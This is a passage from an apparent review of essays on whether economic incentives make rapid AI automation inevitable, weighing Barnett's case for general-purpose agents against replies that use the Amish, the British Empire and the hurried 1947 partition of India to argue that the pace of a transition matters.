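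When a reader made a similar proposal, to speed up tools like AlphaFold and slow down language models, Barnett replied that better research alone would not cure ageing or cancer. He argued that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they also needed new industries, such as large plants for making liquid helium. He expects general-purpose agents to do much more good than narrow tools because they could do all the other jobs besides research. He added that the same usefulness makes them risky, so removing the danger would mean losing some of the benefit.

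That is a serious objection to relying on narrow AI. It also means that the most valuable systems need the most preparation, which is a problem for anyone who wants them as soon as possible.

### Could people learn to steer?

The essay assumes that economic incentives are "unavoidable". They may be unavoidable for a company that acts alone, but incentives partly depend on laws and agreements, and people might get better at making them. *The Choice Transition*, an earlier essay on the forces that shape history, notes that humans can already steer events on a small or medium scale, as they do in mass vaccination campaigns, but mostly don't try on the largest scales and often fail when they do. It describes a possible future in which farsighted, deliberate steering gains enough influence to shape every later force.

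If that is possible, humanity may not always behave like a stream, even if it often has. But if full automation is twenty years away and people need a century to learn to cooperate on that scale, they will learn too late. Permanent control over the future could also be terrible in the wrong hands. The reply is stronger when applied to smaller goals, because governments don't have to control the course of history to agree on a few rules for AI, and each year of delay gives them more time to try.

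### A determinist who disagrees

*Water Above the Ocean* accepts a good deal of determinism. For example, it says that societies that grow rice, which needs shared irrigation, develop differently from those that grow wheat, which suits family farms. For the same reason, it expresses fear about what will happen to citizens when their governments no longer need their work.

The reply also uses the image of the stream to argue the opposite. Water runs downhill, but plenty of it is in lakes and clouds, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The Amish still live much as they choose, despite the incentives of modern life. Their case shows that exceptions can last a long time, although the Amish don't have to defend themselves against a better-armed neighbour, and their example has not kept the rest of America from modernising.

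The best argument in the reply concerns the British Empire. According to the reply, America, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent eventually, because Britain was too small to govern them forever. But America fought a war, Canada and Australia gained power gradually, and India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. All four became independent, but the differences in how they did so still matter today.

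India is also an example of people hastening something inevitable. In February 1947 the British government announced that it would leave by June 1948. A few months later it brought the date forward to August 1947, and officials published the new border with Pakistan two days after independence. Many historians blame the hurry for some of the killing during partition, while others think a longer wait would have made the violence worse. Both sides agree that independence was coming, so they argue about what the extra ten months would have changed.

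*Water Above the Ocean* opposes a unilateral American halt to AI development, raises concern about children who will die if progress is slow, and supports a faster rollout of self-driving cars. But the reply goes too far in claiming that speed increases every risk of the transition, since a faster transition also leaves less time for some disasters that AI might prevent. Its main complaint, that going faster leaves society less time to plan and adapt, is fairer. The benefits of speed may be worth that loss, but people who recommend going faster should argue that they are.
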